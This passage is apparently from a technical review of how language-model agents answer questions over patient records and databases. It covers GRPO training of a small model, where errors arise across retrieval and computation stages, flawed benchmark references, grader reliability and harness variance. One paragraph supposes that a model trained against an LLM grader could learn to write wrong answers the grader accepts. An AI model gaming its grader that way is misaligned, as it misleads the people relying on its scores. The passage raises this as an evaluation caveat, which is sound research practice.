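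Neither explanation accounts for the 94 correct answers that the loop lost on questions with no matching records. One possible cause is a difference in the prompts. The loop's prompt required the agent to put its answer after a fixed phrase, and an agent that ran out of room would never write that phrase. A single-turn agent only had to say that it could not find the information, which may have counted as correct.

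### Training a small model to use the loop

The 2025 agents received only instructions and a few examples of how to use the loop. Knorr and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and learns from a reward for the successful ones.

As in the 2025 comparison, the agent had a retriever and a Python interpreter. It also had a "finish" action for submitting its answer. In training, it had up to six turns per question and received a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether answers were correct, and a physician who checked 424 of its decisions agreed with 96.2% of them.

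The training method, called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model attempt each question eight times and compares the attempts with one another. If r is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

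The researchers tried three recipes:

| Recipe | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO with equal limits on raising and lowering the probability of a piece of text | 64% |
| The same, with a higher limit on raising it | 62% |
| The same as the second, without groups in which all eight attempts got the same reward | 77% |

Leaving out the uninformative groups made by far the biggest difference. Before training, the model failed all five test attempts on about 53% of the validation questions, so groups in which every attempt failed were probably common early in training. Later, groups in which every attempt was correct would have become more common.

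These are the scores on the 424 validation questions, all in the same harness. The pass@5 column allows five attempts per question.

| Model | Average score | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3% | 68.6% |
| o4-mini | 46.9% | Not given |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.9% | Not given |
| GLM-5 | 58.7% | Not given |
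| Qwen3-8B after training | 76.7% | 79.7% |

The trained model's average score is well above the untrained model's pass@5, so training did more than help the model choose among answers it could already reach in a few attempts. Five attempts raised the trained model's score by only 3 points, so it tends to get the same questions right each time, and a majority vote would help very little.

The comparison with the larger models is less even. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but was not trained on this benchmark, while Qwen3-8B was trained on it for thousands of steps. The result shows that training on a narrow task can make up for a large difference in size, but not that a small model is generally better at reading patient records.

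Training also reduced the number of turns. In a post in *FHIR Agents*, three of the researchers, Knorr, Bremer and Schweingruber (2026), report that the untrained model took up to 12 turns to reach correct answers, while the trained model answered most questions in well under six. Any attempt without an answer after six turns earned no reward, which would have favored shorter solutions even though the reward included no bonus for speed.

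Most of the remaining failures involved links between documents, especially from prescriptions to the Medication documents that name the drugs. The retriever could already fetch both sets, so the agent mainly had to match them by printing the Medication's ID from the prescription and then looking up the document with that ID. It managed this on some questions but not reliably. Knorr and colleagues suggest that longer training would help, but they did not test this. Improvements on one type of record sometimes coincided with losses on another.

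### Whether the training would transfer

All the training and validation questions concern the same 100 patients on one server. Knorr and colleagues do not say whether they kept any patients out of training. If they divided the questions at random, each patient would have about 4 validation questions and up to 25 training questions, and nearly every validation patient would also appear in training. The question templates would overlap too, because the whole benchmark has only 80 of them by Verily's count.

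Even if the patients were separated, the validation questions would still use the same local codes, drug names and links between documents, so they would not test transfer to another hospital. In their post, Knorr and colleagues say the agent learns how the data is organized on this server, and they propose training it again for each hospital. This is reasonable for a hospital that can produce enough questions with known answers, but the 77% score does not predict how the trained model would do on an unfamiliar server.

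Other benchmarks separate training and test data more strictly. Cuturrufo and colleagues assigned 157 patients to training, 34 to development and 34 to testing, with no patient in more than one group. BIRD goes further by testing models on databases that are not in its training set, so Kakkar and colleagues' SQL agent had to work with unfamiliar schemas.

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on transfer. Its method builds a short list of written instructions, called skills, without changing the model's weights. After each batch of practice tasks, a model reads the failures and proposes changes to the list. The system accepts a change only if it fixes more tasks than it breaks on a separate set of examples.

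On Moll and colleagues' own test split of the patient-record benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 51.5% without skills and 58.2% with skills it had learned on that benchmark. Skills from two other medical benchmarks that also use FHIR lowered the score to 47.2% and 45.7%. The researchers explain that tools are called differently in those benchmarks, so the borrowed skills made the agent write malformed calls. The drops are uncertain because results varied by 7 to 9 points between runs. Still, the general knowledge of FHIR in the borrowed skills was evidently not enough to help.

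The 58.2% and the 76.7% are not directly comparable because Moll and colleagues used exact matching, Knorr and colleagues used a model as judge, and the two studies used different sets of questions. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might score much higher without special training.

### When extra turns do harm

An agent can run out of turns before it finishes. On another medical benchmark, MedAgentBench-v2, agents had eight actions per task. Moll and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 failed most often by using up all eight on two types of task in which the server returned search results one page at a time. If each page takes one action, an agent can read at most seven pages and still have one action left to answer. None of the learning methods they tried solved this problem. If the harness allowed it, a program with a loop could fetch all the pages in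 one action.

A single turn can also use up a token budget. *BAP-SQL* (2026) describes agents that run a very broad query and get back so many rows that little room is left for the rest of the task. The paper's system changes the query before running it, because shortening the output afterward is too late if those tokens already count against the budget.

Long sessions are often a sign of trouble. In *Synthetic Hospital*, agents that failed to return a usable answer had read 145,000 tokens on average, compared with 60,000 for those that succeeded. Harder tasks probably account for part of the difference, so the extra reading may not have caused the failures. But a session that runs far longer than usual is a good candidate for stopping or human review.

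Repairs can fail repeatedly if the error message doesn't give the model enough information. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately made medical agents' tools fail, and built MedGuard, software that checks results and retries failed calls. MedGuard helped most models, but on one set of 138 tasks it reduced the number Qwen3.5-9B completed from 125 to 69, even when the tools worked normally.

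Judging from the logs, the 56 newly failed tasks appear to have failed because MedGuard had replaced detailed messages about incorrect search parameters with a general notice that verification had failed. In all of them, the model repeated its invalid requests after receiving this notice and never made the required change to the record. For Cypher queries, raw error messages worked nearly as well as detailed advice, but those messages still identified the problem.

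The agent can also lose information it needs later. If the history outgrows the context window, the harness has to shorten or remove part of it, and the model may repeat an old mistake if the error message is deleted. Prokopiou and colleagues keep a list of failed queries in the prompt, which takes up little space, and tell the model not to repeat them.

Retrying is riskier when an agent changes records than when it only reads them. Zhan and colleagues tested 60 cases in which a server saved a new record but the confirmation never arrived. A version of Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicate records with a simple rule to retry after an error, 5 without the rule, and none when MedGuard checked whether the record existed before retrying.

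These checks use tool calls, so the researchers also limited every agent to 12 calls, including any that MedGuard made. Under this limit, MedGuard still raised the success rate of three of the four models by 14 to 21 points. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Written instructions on how to recover from faults were much less reliable. In a separate test without the 12-call limit, they raised Ministral-3-8B's success rate from 49.0% to 59.9%, but slightly lowered the rates of Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B.

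## At which step answers go wrong

If an agent reports 3 prescriptions when the patient had 4, it may have missed a record, or it may have fetched all 4 and miscounted. A better retriever would fix the first problem and a code interpreter would fix the second, so a team has to know which one occurred to choose the right fix.

To answer a question about structured data, an agent has to get through five stages:

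| Stage | What the agent has to do | An error at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the question | Decide what the words mean | Counting doses given when the user meant prescriptions |
| Find the data | Choose tables, record types and filters | Searching for a code that the hospital doesn't use |
| Plan the computation | Choose the steps and their order | Leaving out one of the question's conditions |
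| Carry it out | Read and count, or write and run a program | Looking for a drug's name in the wrong field |
| Report the answer | State the result in the form the question asks for | Dropping an item from a list |

In a multi-turn loop, an agent moves back and forth between these stages, and an error at one stage can hide an error at another. If an agent searches the wrong table, its answer doesn't show whether it would have calculated correctly with the right one. Fixing one stage will therefore usually correct fewer answers than there were errors at that stage.

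### Complete and incomplete retrieval

The boundary between finding the data and using it is the easiest to measure, because a benchmark can list the records that each question needs. Let c be the share of questions for which the agent retrieved every needed record. Let a₁ be the share of those questions that it answered correctly, and a₀ the share it answered correctly among the rest. Then

accuracy = c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀

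Suppose an agent has complete retrieval for 60% of the questions and answers 70% of those correctly. It also gets 10% of the others right, mostly by luck on yes-or-no questions. (These numbers are invented.) Its accuracy is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

The agent gets 54% of the questions wrong, 36% after incomplete retrieval and 18% after complete retrieval. Although errors after incomplete retrieval are twice as common, raising the share of questions with complete retrieval (c) from 60% to 80% would improve overall accuracy only as much as raising accuracy after complete retrieval (a₁) from 70% to 90%. Either change would bring overall accuracy to 58%. Better retrieval doesn't help more because the agent would still get 30% of the questions with newly complete retrieval wrong.

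Average recall is not a substitute for c. If 100 counting questions need 10 records each, one agent might find 9 of the 10 records every time, while another finds all 10 for 90 questions and none for the rest. Both have an average recall of 0.9, but c is 0 for the first agent and 0.9 for the second. The first agent will get every count wrong unless another mistake happens to cancel out the missing record. The two measures agree only when the agent finds either all or none of the records for each question, as it must when each question needs a single record.

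The recall figures that Lee and colleagues published for each type of record appear to be all-or-nothing scores, so they can serve as c. They did not publish a₁ and a₀, but the counts set limits on where the errors can have happened. These are approximate numbers of questions for o4-mini in the loop with code:

| Resource needed | Questions | Every record retrieved | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
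| Observation | 1,146 | 730 | 422 | 724 |
| Medication or MedicationRequest | 498 | 99 | 69 | 429 |
| Encounter | 392 | 386 | 311 | 81 |

On observation questions, the agent retrieved every needed record 730 times but gave only 422 correct answers, so at least 308 of its 724 wrong answers came after complete retrieval. On medication questions, it retrieved every needed record only 99 times, so at least 330 of the 429 wrong answers followed incomplete retrieval. On encounter questions, retrieval was incomplete only 6 times, so at least 75 of the 81 wrong answers arose in later stages.

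So the same agent on the same benchmark failed mainly at retrieval for one type of record and mainly after it for another. A single figure for the whole benchmark would hide this. (The published totals for this design don't quite add up, so the counts could be off, but the contrast between medications and Encounters is too large for that to matter.)

### A search in the wrong place

Lee and colleagues describe a retrieval error that is very hard to notice from the answer. The question was how many times a patient "had ostomy (output)" since December 3, 2133. An ostomy is a surgical opening through which waste leaves the body, and nurses record the amount.

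The agent fetched the patient's 98 Procedures and wrote a program to count those named "Ostomy (output)" between that date and the end of the month. It found none and answered 0. The correct answer was 68. The agent did not search the patient's Observations, where the hospital stores these measurements under the code 226582.

Choosing Procedures was reasonable, since making an ostomy is a surgical procedure. Nothing later revealed the mistake. The retriever returned plenty of documents, the program ran without an error, and 0 looked like a plausible count.

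An agent can guard against this by looking further when it gets a zero. It could search the names in the other record types for "ostomy" before it answers, which would take another turn or two. Stating in the prompt that measured outputs are Observations would take less work, but whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance that agents will need that information.

In another of their examples, the error came after the search. Asked how many hemoglobin tests a patient had received since July 2184, the agent fetched all 176 Observations, which included everything it needed. Its program then matched on the word "hemoglobin" instead of the code for that test, 51222, and counted an extra result whose label contained the word, so it answered 3 instead of 2. Relying on a standard code had made a query generator fail on breathing rates, so matching on either codes or labels is unsafe without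 checking the data.

### The Data Agent Benchmark

The 2025 agents worked through a restrictive retriever. More recent agents usually have direct access to the databases and make different errors. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents the Data Agent Benchmark, which has 104 questions over 17 datasets stored in PostgreSQL, MongoDB, SQLite and DuckDB.

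The benchmark is based on interviews with six companies that were building language-model agents for structured data. It uses public data chosen to reproduce the companies' difficulties, made messier because public data is mostly clean. Every question needs data from at least two databases. In 73% of the questions, the same item has differently written identifiers in different places, such as "bid_123" and "bref_123" for one book. In 84%, the agent has to extract a value from free text, and 62% need specialist knowledge, such as which stock price to use when measuring volatility.

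Some of the damage is severe. In the government spending data, one contract's value might read "1.5M", another's "one million five hundred thousand dollars" and a third's "$1,050,000 + $450,000". The researchers also swapped characters at random in the award numbers, as a bad scanner would, separately in each table that an agent has to match.

Three agents each attempted every question five times, using a description of the databases and a file of hints about the messy data. The table shows the share of correct attempts, averaged in two ways. Ma and colleagues give every dataset equal weight, although the datasets range from 2 to 13 questions. The second average gives every question equal weight. Both this average and the cost per correct answer are calculated from their scores for each dataset.

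| Model and harness | Correct, by dataset | Correct, by question | Total cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 57% | 55% | $484 | $1.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in a reason-and-act loop | 52% | 48% | $294 | $1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 48% | 50% | $705 | $2.73 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first either way, but the other two swap places. With five attempts at each question, the best agent solved only 70%. About a third of each agent's cost came from one dataset of software vulnerabilities, which contains 95 MB of free text. No agent got more than 18% of its attempts on that dataset right.

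Newer models have surpassed all three. Ma and colleagues report 29 submissions to the public leaderboard but not their scores. EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark* page describes an earlier version of the benchmark with 54 questions over 12 datasets, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Part of the cost difference comes from how the agents write code. GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program that inspected the tables, queried them and combined the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the same work into many small commands and averaged 31 model calls per attempt, compared with 16 for GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues conclude that writing larger programs at the start is more cost-efficient than exploring step by step.

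That's plausible, but the two agents also differ in model, harness and price per token, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of program size. GPT-5.5 did explore the data, using about half of its tool calls only to look at schemas or sample rows, a larger share than the other two agents.

### Wrong plans and faulty programs

Two of the researchers defined five kinds of failure after reading 30 failed runs on a dataset of book reviews. GPT-5 then labeled 196 failed runs from all the datasets, and GPT-5.4 labeled the same runs as a check. The table leaves out runtime errors, which were rare and did not need a model to label them.

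| Failure | Example from the book reviews | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | Taking part of a book's ISBN for its year of publication | 57% | 44% |
| Wrong plan | Averaging each book's average instead of all the ratings | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | Looking for a book's language in the wrong columns | 11% | 13% |
| No real attempt | | 1% | 1% |

It is easy to plan the wrong calculation. Suppose one book has a single rating of 5 and another has 99 ratings of 3. The average of the two books' average ratings is 4, but the average of all 100 ratings is 3.02. If the plan uses the wrong average, the answer will be wrong even when the program computes it correctly.

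Ma and colleagues conclude that agents usually find the right data and then fail to plan or carry out the computation. Both judges attributed only about one failure in eight or nine to the choice of data, but they agreed much less on how to divide the rest. GPT-5 found nearly twice as many faulty implementations as wrong plans, while GPT-5.4 found about the same number of each. Cohen's kappa for their agreement on these categories was between 0.42 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

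One researcher also labeled 30 of the runs by hand. The labels matched GPT-5's exactly in 20 cases, partly in 3 and not at all in 7. With that much disagreement, a team can't use the benchmark to decide whether to work on planning or on coding first.

Whether a failure counts as a wrong plan or wrong data also depends on the definitions. In one run, the agent fetched only the first 200 reviews and the first 500 books, although the question didn't call for a limit. The researchers count this as a wrong plan because the agent added a step that didn't belong. By the measures used for the patient records, it is a retrieval failure, since recall would be well below 1. Some of the failures under "wrong plan" and "faulty implementation" are therefore probably incomplete retrieval by the recall measure.

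hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*, which covers a talk by Shankar, adds that agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it after the data had contradicted it. This is a risk of writing one big program at the start. The exploring only pays off if the agent changes its plan when it finds something unexpected.

Most errors at the reporting stage don't show up in these figures. The grading software accepts a response that contains everything in the reference answer, even if it also contains wrong items. An agent that lists all 15 right books and 5 wrong ones passes, while one that lists only 14 of the 15 fails.

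### Patterns that miss what they should find

Many of the faulty programs had to pull a value out of free text. The agents nearly always did this with regular expressions, patterns that describe the characters to look for. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs that passed text to a language model, and only for a set of news articles.

Patterns work well for text with a fixed form. In a dataset of cancer patients, however, a pattern for "MALE" also matched inside "FEMALE" and gave some patients the wrong sex. In the book reviews, one program found every four-digit number starting with 19 or 20 and returned the smallest. For a book published in 2004, that was 1932, part of the ISBN.

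An agent could have caught both errors by printing a few matches next to the original text. Patent dates are harder because they appear in forms like "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and no pattern the agents wrote covered all of them. All three agents failed every attempt on the patent questions. These questions also require a moving average over technical classification codes, so better date parsing might not have been enough.

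Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents ready-made extraction tools, such as date parsers or a language model that a program can call. Recursive language models already let programs call a language model. Gemini could not do this in the experiment because its four tools could only list tables, run queries, run Python and submit an answer, and the researchers had turned off network access. Its reliance on patterns was therefore partly a result of the harness.

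### Failure counts from two other benchmarks

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks over 121 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The subjects range from share prices to law. The researchers graded each attempt against checkpoints drawn from a successful run of the task, not on its final answer. To pass a checkpoint, an agent must call a certain tool (or an equivalent) with suitable arguments, or a certain value must appear in its results. A task counts as solved only if all three attempts pass.

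The best model solved 51% of the tasks. Across all the models, success fell from 39% on tasks that needed one or two linked tool calls to 13% on those that needed five or more. The software sorted the missed checkpoints as follows:

| Missed checkpoint | Share |
|---|---|
| A required value never appeared | 49% |
| The agent never called a required tool | 32% |
| The agent used wrong arguments | 18% |
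| The agent called the right tool on the wrong server | 1.5% |

Kamiński and colleagues call the first group "incomplete aggregation" and conclude that agents mainly fail by not finishing work that takes several steps. The results by length support that conclusion. But the label is based only on which check failed, and a value can be missing either because the agent stopped early or because it fetched the wrong record.

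The checks were also strict. When people reviewed one model's runs, they accepted 230 of the 461 that the software had marked as failed and rejected only 26 of the 514 that it had passed. If other models are similar, a large share of the counted failures were acceptable solutions that used a different approach.

*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data files instead of a server. Its 344 tasks come from 15 fields, including lending, health care and sport, and average about six files and 493 MB of data each. Across pairings of three models with four harnesses, scores ranged from 31.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 48.8% for Kimi K2.5, both in Codex.

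Data analysis, such as summarizing data and calculating statistics, accounted for the largest share of the failures, although agents used other skills more often. Merging data from different sources and cleaning text were two of the three weakest skills, averaged over all the agents. Both also caused trouble in the Data Agent Benchmark.

Other failures came from a poor match between the model and its harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stopped before producing a solution when run in Codex. In marketing tasks, where single files can exceed 1 GB, several agents reloaded the data at every step and ran out of time. Smolagents, a harness that keeps loaded data in memory between steps, did best on these tasks.

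Sun and colleagues took samples of the tasks that agents had failed by running out of time and reran them with higher limits on steps or time, but found no significant improvement. The agents mostly spent the extra steps continuing unproductive loops, so running out of time usually resulted from an earlier mistake.

Their results also complicate the advice to write large programs. The highest-scoring agent took the most steps, about 40 per task, and only 60% of them ran successfully. It tried many things quickly and learned from the errors. However, the harness that wrote the largest blocks of code scored best on real estate, by under 2 points. The other harnesses wrote smaller pieces of code there, which gave inconsistent results.

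### Why the studies point to different stages

| Study | How the agent reaches the data | How the failures were sorted | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A retriever that returns whole record types | A list of needed records, plus examples read by the researchers | Depends on the type of record |
| Ma and colleagues | Direct queries and Python | A language model chose among causes | Faulty programs and wrong plans |
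| Kamiński and colleagues | A small set of tools that includes all the needed ones | Fixed rules for missed checkpoints | Missing values |
| Sun and colleagues | Files that come with the task | A language model compared the solution with the reference | Data analysis |

The interface accounts for much of the difference. When the files come with the task, an agent can hardly fail to find them, so nearly all its errors occur at later steps. The single-turn patient-record agents could request only one type of record, so they missed data whenever a question needed two.

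Help with the schema works in the same direction. Ma and colleagues labeled only runs in which the agent had received full descriptions and hints, which for the book data included what each table and column holds. The 2025 agents had a list of record types and a few worked examples, but no information on where to find ostomy output.

Stronger models probably also make fewer retrieval errors, since they can inspect a database and correct a bad search, but they attempt harder computations too. In a side experiment, Ma and colleagues ran three models in the same loop on the 54 cheapest questions, and scores ranged from 29% for GPT-5.2 to 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not label those failures, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.2 made more retrieval errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

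The category an error is assigned to depends as much on the labeling method as on the agent. The ostomy error, for example, could be labeled in four different ways. Lee and colleagues call it a retrieval failure, and in the Data Agent Benchmark it would be wrong data. Under Kamiński and colleagues' rules, it would probably count as a wrong argument, a missing value or both. Sun and colleagues have no category for searching in the wrong place, so a judge would have to choose something like data manipulation.

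A team should therefore be careful about using these percentages to decide what to fix. It is safer to take a few dozen of its own agent's failures, list the records each question needed, and check whether the agent had them.

### Giving the agent what it needs

Labels depend on someone's judgment about why a run failed. A more direct method is to give the agent the correct output of one stage and measure how much its score rises.

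Ma and colleagues did this for the schema by running the same questions with less help:

| Model | Descriptions and hints | Descriptions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 50% | 43% |

The descriptions raised scores by 1 to 7 points. Without them, the agents made 3 to 9 more tool calls per attempt than with full help and worked out most of the schema. A model that writes a single query can't work out the schema this way. In the industrial-maintenance experiment, where GPT-4o wrote graph queries, wrong names in the schema description were one of the main reasons for a poor first result.

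The hints seem to make almost no difference on average, but the average hides large effects in both directions. On a set of song sales with inconsistent titles, GPT-5.5 fell from 67% to 27% without the hints and Gemini from 73% to 27%. On a set of city building projects, all three agents did better without them, and GPT-5.5 rose from 20% to 48%. (Each dataset has only a few questions and some of these runs were incomplete, so the individual figures are rough.)

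Hints can do harm because they apply to a whole dataset, including questions for which they are irrelevant. On one question about customer records, an agent had the right answer but changed it to a wrong one after reading an irrelevant hint about damaged identifiers. Without the hint, it was right in two attempts out of five. Hints might avoid this problem if each described a single column and was shown to the agent only when it used that column.

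Kamiński and colleagues ran a similar test with tools. They took 150 of their tasks and varied which tools the agent could see. In two of the conditions below, a similarity search chose the tools from a catalog of 1,168. These are the results of single attempts by MiniMax M3:

| Tools on offer | Tasks with every needed tool on offer | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| A small set chosen to include the needed tools | 100% | 44.0% |
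| 8 tools chosen by search | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| 32 tools chosen by search | 75.3% | 36.7% |
| All 1,168 tools | 100% | 36.0% |

The score fell 20 points when a search for 8 tools replaced the chosen set. It fell 8 points when the agent had the whole catalog, where no tool was missing but the agent had to ignore more than a thousand irrelevant ones. The 8-point drop is uncertain, because each score has a margin of about 8 points and the researchers tested only this model with the full catalog. Still, missing tools evidently lowered the score more than extra ones did.

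The formula for accuracy fits these results closely. When a needed tool was missing, agents succeeded in only 1 of 1,905 attempts, so a₀ is practically zero. With 8 tools from the search, a₁ is 24.0/48.0, or 50%. When the agent always had the right tools, it solved 44% of all the tasks, compared with the 50% this value of a₁ would predict. Chance could explain the gap. Another likely reason is that the search found every tool more often for short tasks, which are easier, so the tasks used to calculate a₁ were easier than average.

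The loss from the search also grew with the model's ability, from 16 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the four models in this test, to 23 for Qwen3.7 Max, the strongest. A stronger model loses more because it would have solved more of the tasks that the search made impossible. As models improve, poor retrieval will therefore account for a growing share of the remaining errors, unless the models do the searching themselves.

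Neither experiment supplies the records themselves. The patient-record benchmark could support a test that does, since it lists the documents each question needs, but giving the agent exactly those documents would make the test too easy. An agent given only the 68 ostomy measurements could say how many there are without any filtering, and an empty set would reveal that the answer is "no" or "never".

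A fair test would add the missing documents to those the agent had retrieved and change nothing else. The counts for o4-mini give a rough upper limit on the gain. On observation questions, a₁ was at most 422/730 (58%), so complete retrieval might have raised correctness from 37% to at most about 58%. On medication questions, a₁ was at most 69/99 (70%), so correctness might have risen from 14% to at most about 70%. The true gains would probably be smaller, because some of the correct answers were lucky and the questions with missing records are likely to be harder, as they apparently were in the test with tools.

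## How far the scores can be trusted

Scores can be compared only if the reference answers are right, the grading is reliable and every design is tested under fair conditions. A fault in any of these can make one design look better than another when it isn't.

### Wrong reference answers

Reference answers usually come from queries that people wrote, which can contain mistakes. Jin and colleagues checked two popular text-to-SQL benchmarks for them. An agent running OpenAI's o3 first tested the reference queries against the databases and reported anything suspicious. SQL experts reviewed every report, then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases.

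An audit found errors in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development questions. It also found errors in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (62.8%). In both benchmarks, about 58% of the flawed questions involved a misunderstanding of the data or schema. For example, five BIRD queries about California schools failed to exclude school districts, which are in the same table, and a Spider 2.0-Snow weather query swapped latitude and longitude.

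These rates include ambiguous questions, whose reference answers may still be reasonable. But the experts did not review every question the agent had passed, so they may have missed some errors.

To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 BIRD development questions, corrected the 48 that needed it, and reran 16 open-source systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only 100 questions, a few corrections can reorder systems with similar scores, but a 19-point rise is too large to explain this way.

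CHESS had often been marked wrong for correct queries. On 12 questions, it gained credit when only the reference query changed, and 11 of its original queries matched the corrected reference. SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, fell from 56% to 52%. On two questions, it had left out the same keyword as the annotators and lost credit once the reference was fixed. Two questions are weak evidence, but they suggest how flawed references could favor a model trained to imitate annotators over one that works from the question.

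The best score on BIRD's leaderboard was 82% in late August 2026. If BIRD's hidden test set has the same share of flawed questions as Mini-Dev, only about 47% of its questions are sound, so at least 35 of those 82 points come from flawed ones. Some of those answers may still be right, since a faulty query can return the correct result by luck, but a lead of a few points near the top is poor evidence that a system writes better SQL.

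The reference answers in the 2025 patient-record comparison also come from SQL queries. Errors in these answers would affect every design, and would usually shrink the measured differences between designs rather than create false ones. If a share w of the references is wrong and no design matches them, a true gap g shrinks to (1 − w) × g, so with 20% wrong references, a 30-point gap would be measured as 24 points. Wrong references create a false gap only if they match one design's typical mistakes. A faulty reference query that returned 0 would favor agents whose programs often return 0.

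### Three ways to grade an answer

Exact matching gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject good answers over details. Jin and colleagues found seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions that an agent could pass only by removing quotation marks from its output, a requirement not stated in the questions.

The checks in the Data Agent Benchmark are more lenient and ignore wrong items alongside a correct answer. Ma and colleagues search the reply for the right name, allowing spelling differences of about 20% of the name's length on average, or for a number close enough to the right one. If the answer were a single American state, an agent that listed all fifty would pass. This keeps grading automatic, but it favors agents that give long replies over those that commit to one answer.

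A language model can grade free text more flexibly. Lee and colleagues used o4-mini and had people review 500 of its verdicts:

| Grader's verdict | Answers | People agreed | People disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 331 | 323 | 8 |
| Incorrect | 169 | 160 | 9 |

The grader, o4-mini, agreed with people on about 97% of the sampled answers. Its errors nearly cancel out, since it marked 331 answers correct and people would have marked 332. However, o4-mini was also one of the tested models, and it may have been more lenient with answers in its own style. The grader also marked 66% of the sample correct, although no agent scored above 50% on the benchmark, so its error rate may differ on a more typical mix of answers.

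The grader that Knorr and colleagues used agreed with a physician on 96.2% of 424 answers. Judging from their figures, it wrongly accepted about 9 and wrongly rejected about 7. These answers came from the training recipe that scored 64%, not from the best one, which scored 77%. Because training rewarded the answers this grader accepted, a model could learn to write wrong answers that the grader accepts. A second check on the best model's answers would show whether this happened.

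### What a 3% grading error does to a gap

Let p be the true share of correct answers, m the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured score = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

If m and f are the same for two designs, subtracting their scores gives

measured gap = true gap × (1 − m − f)

In the review of 500 verdicts, m was 9/332, or 2.7%, and f was 8/168, or 4.8%. The measured gap is therefore about 92.5% of the true one. Grading errors of this kind slightly shrink the measured gap but cannot reverse it.

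Grading errors can distort a comparison if they differ between designs, for example because one design gives bare numbers and another gives long explanations. In the worst case, a 3% error rate raises one score by 3 points and lowers the other by 3, which changes the gap by 6 points.

| Published gap | True gap if errors affect both designs equally | Range in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (adding a loop without code) | About 2 | −4 to 8 |
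| 30 points (adding code in a loop) | About 32 | 24 to 36 |

Grading errors alone could explain the small loss from adding a loop without code, but not the large gain from adding code to the loop.

### Chance and the harness

The same agent can get different scores on the same questions. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used such reruns to judge whether harnesses really differ. They ran seven models in three harnesses, mostly on coding tasks, and then repeated many of the runs without changing anything. They also tested one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 150 questions from the data-analysis benchmark DABstep:

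| Harness | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74.0% | 74.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| OpenCode | 71.3% | 75.3% |

Claude Code came first in one round and last in the other. The averages differ by about 1 point, but repeating a run changed the score by up to 4 points.

A simple formula estimates how large a gap chance can produce. If two agents answer the same n questions, their outcomes differ on a share d of them, and their scores differ by g, then

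standard error of the gap = √((d − g²) / n)

The 95% margin is about twice the standard error. Rerunning Liu and Han's 45 hardest coding tasks typically changed 13% of the outcomes. If two designs differed on the same share of the 2,931 patient-record questions, the margin for a small gap would be about 1.3 points. But those questions share 80 templates, and if they were only as informative as 80 independent questions, the margin would be about 8 points. Chance cannot explain the 30-point gap, because even with 80 independent questions and designs that differed on 40% of them, the margin would be about 12 points.

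Liu and Han found that no harness was consistently best, but the choice of harness made a real difference with some models. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on about 445 coding tasks, apparently because it did not continue replies cut off at the output limit. But OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks.

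Other studies report similar gaps, often from very few tasks or single runs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another on the same coding benchmark. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks changed by up to 0.267 between harnesses. This difference is only 4 of 15 tasks, and chance alone could change the result by about 2 tasks.

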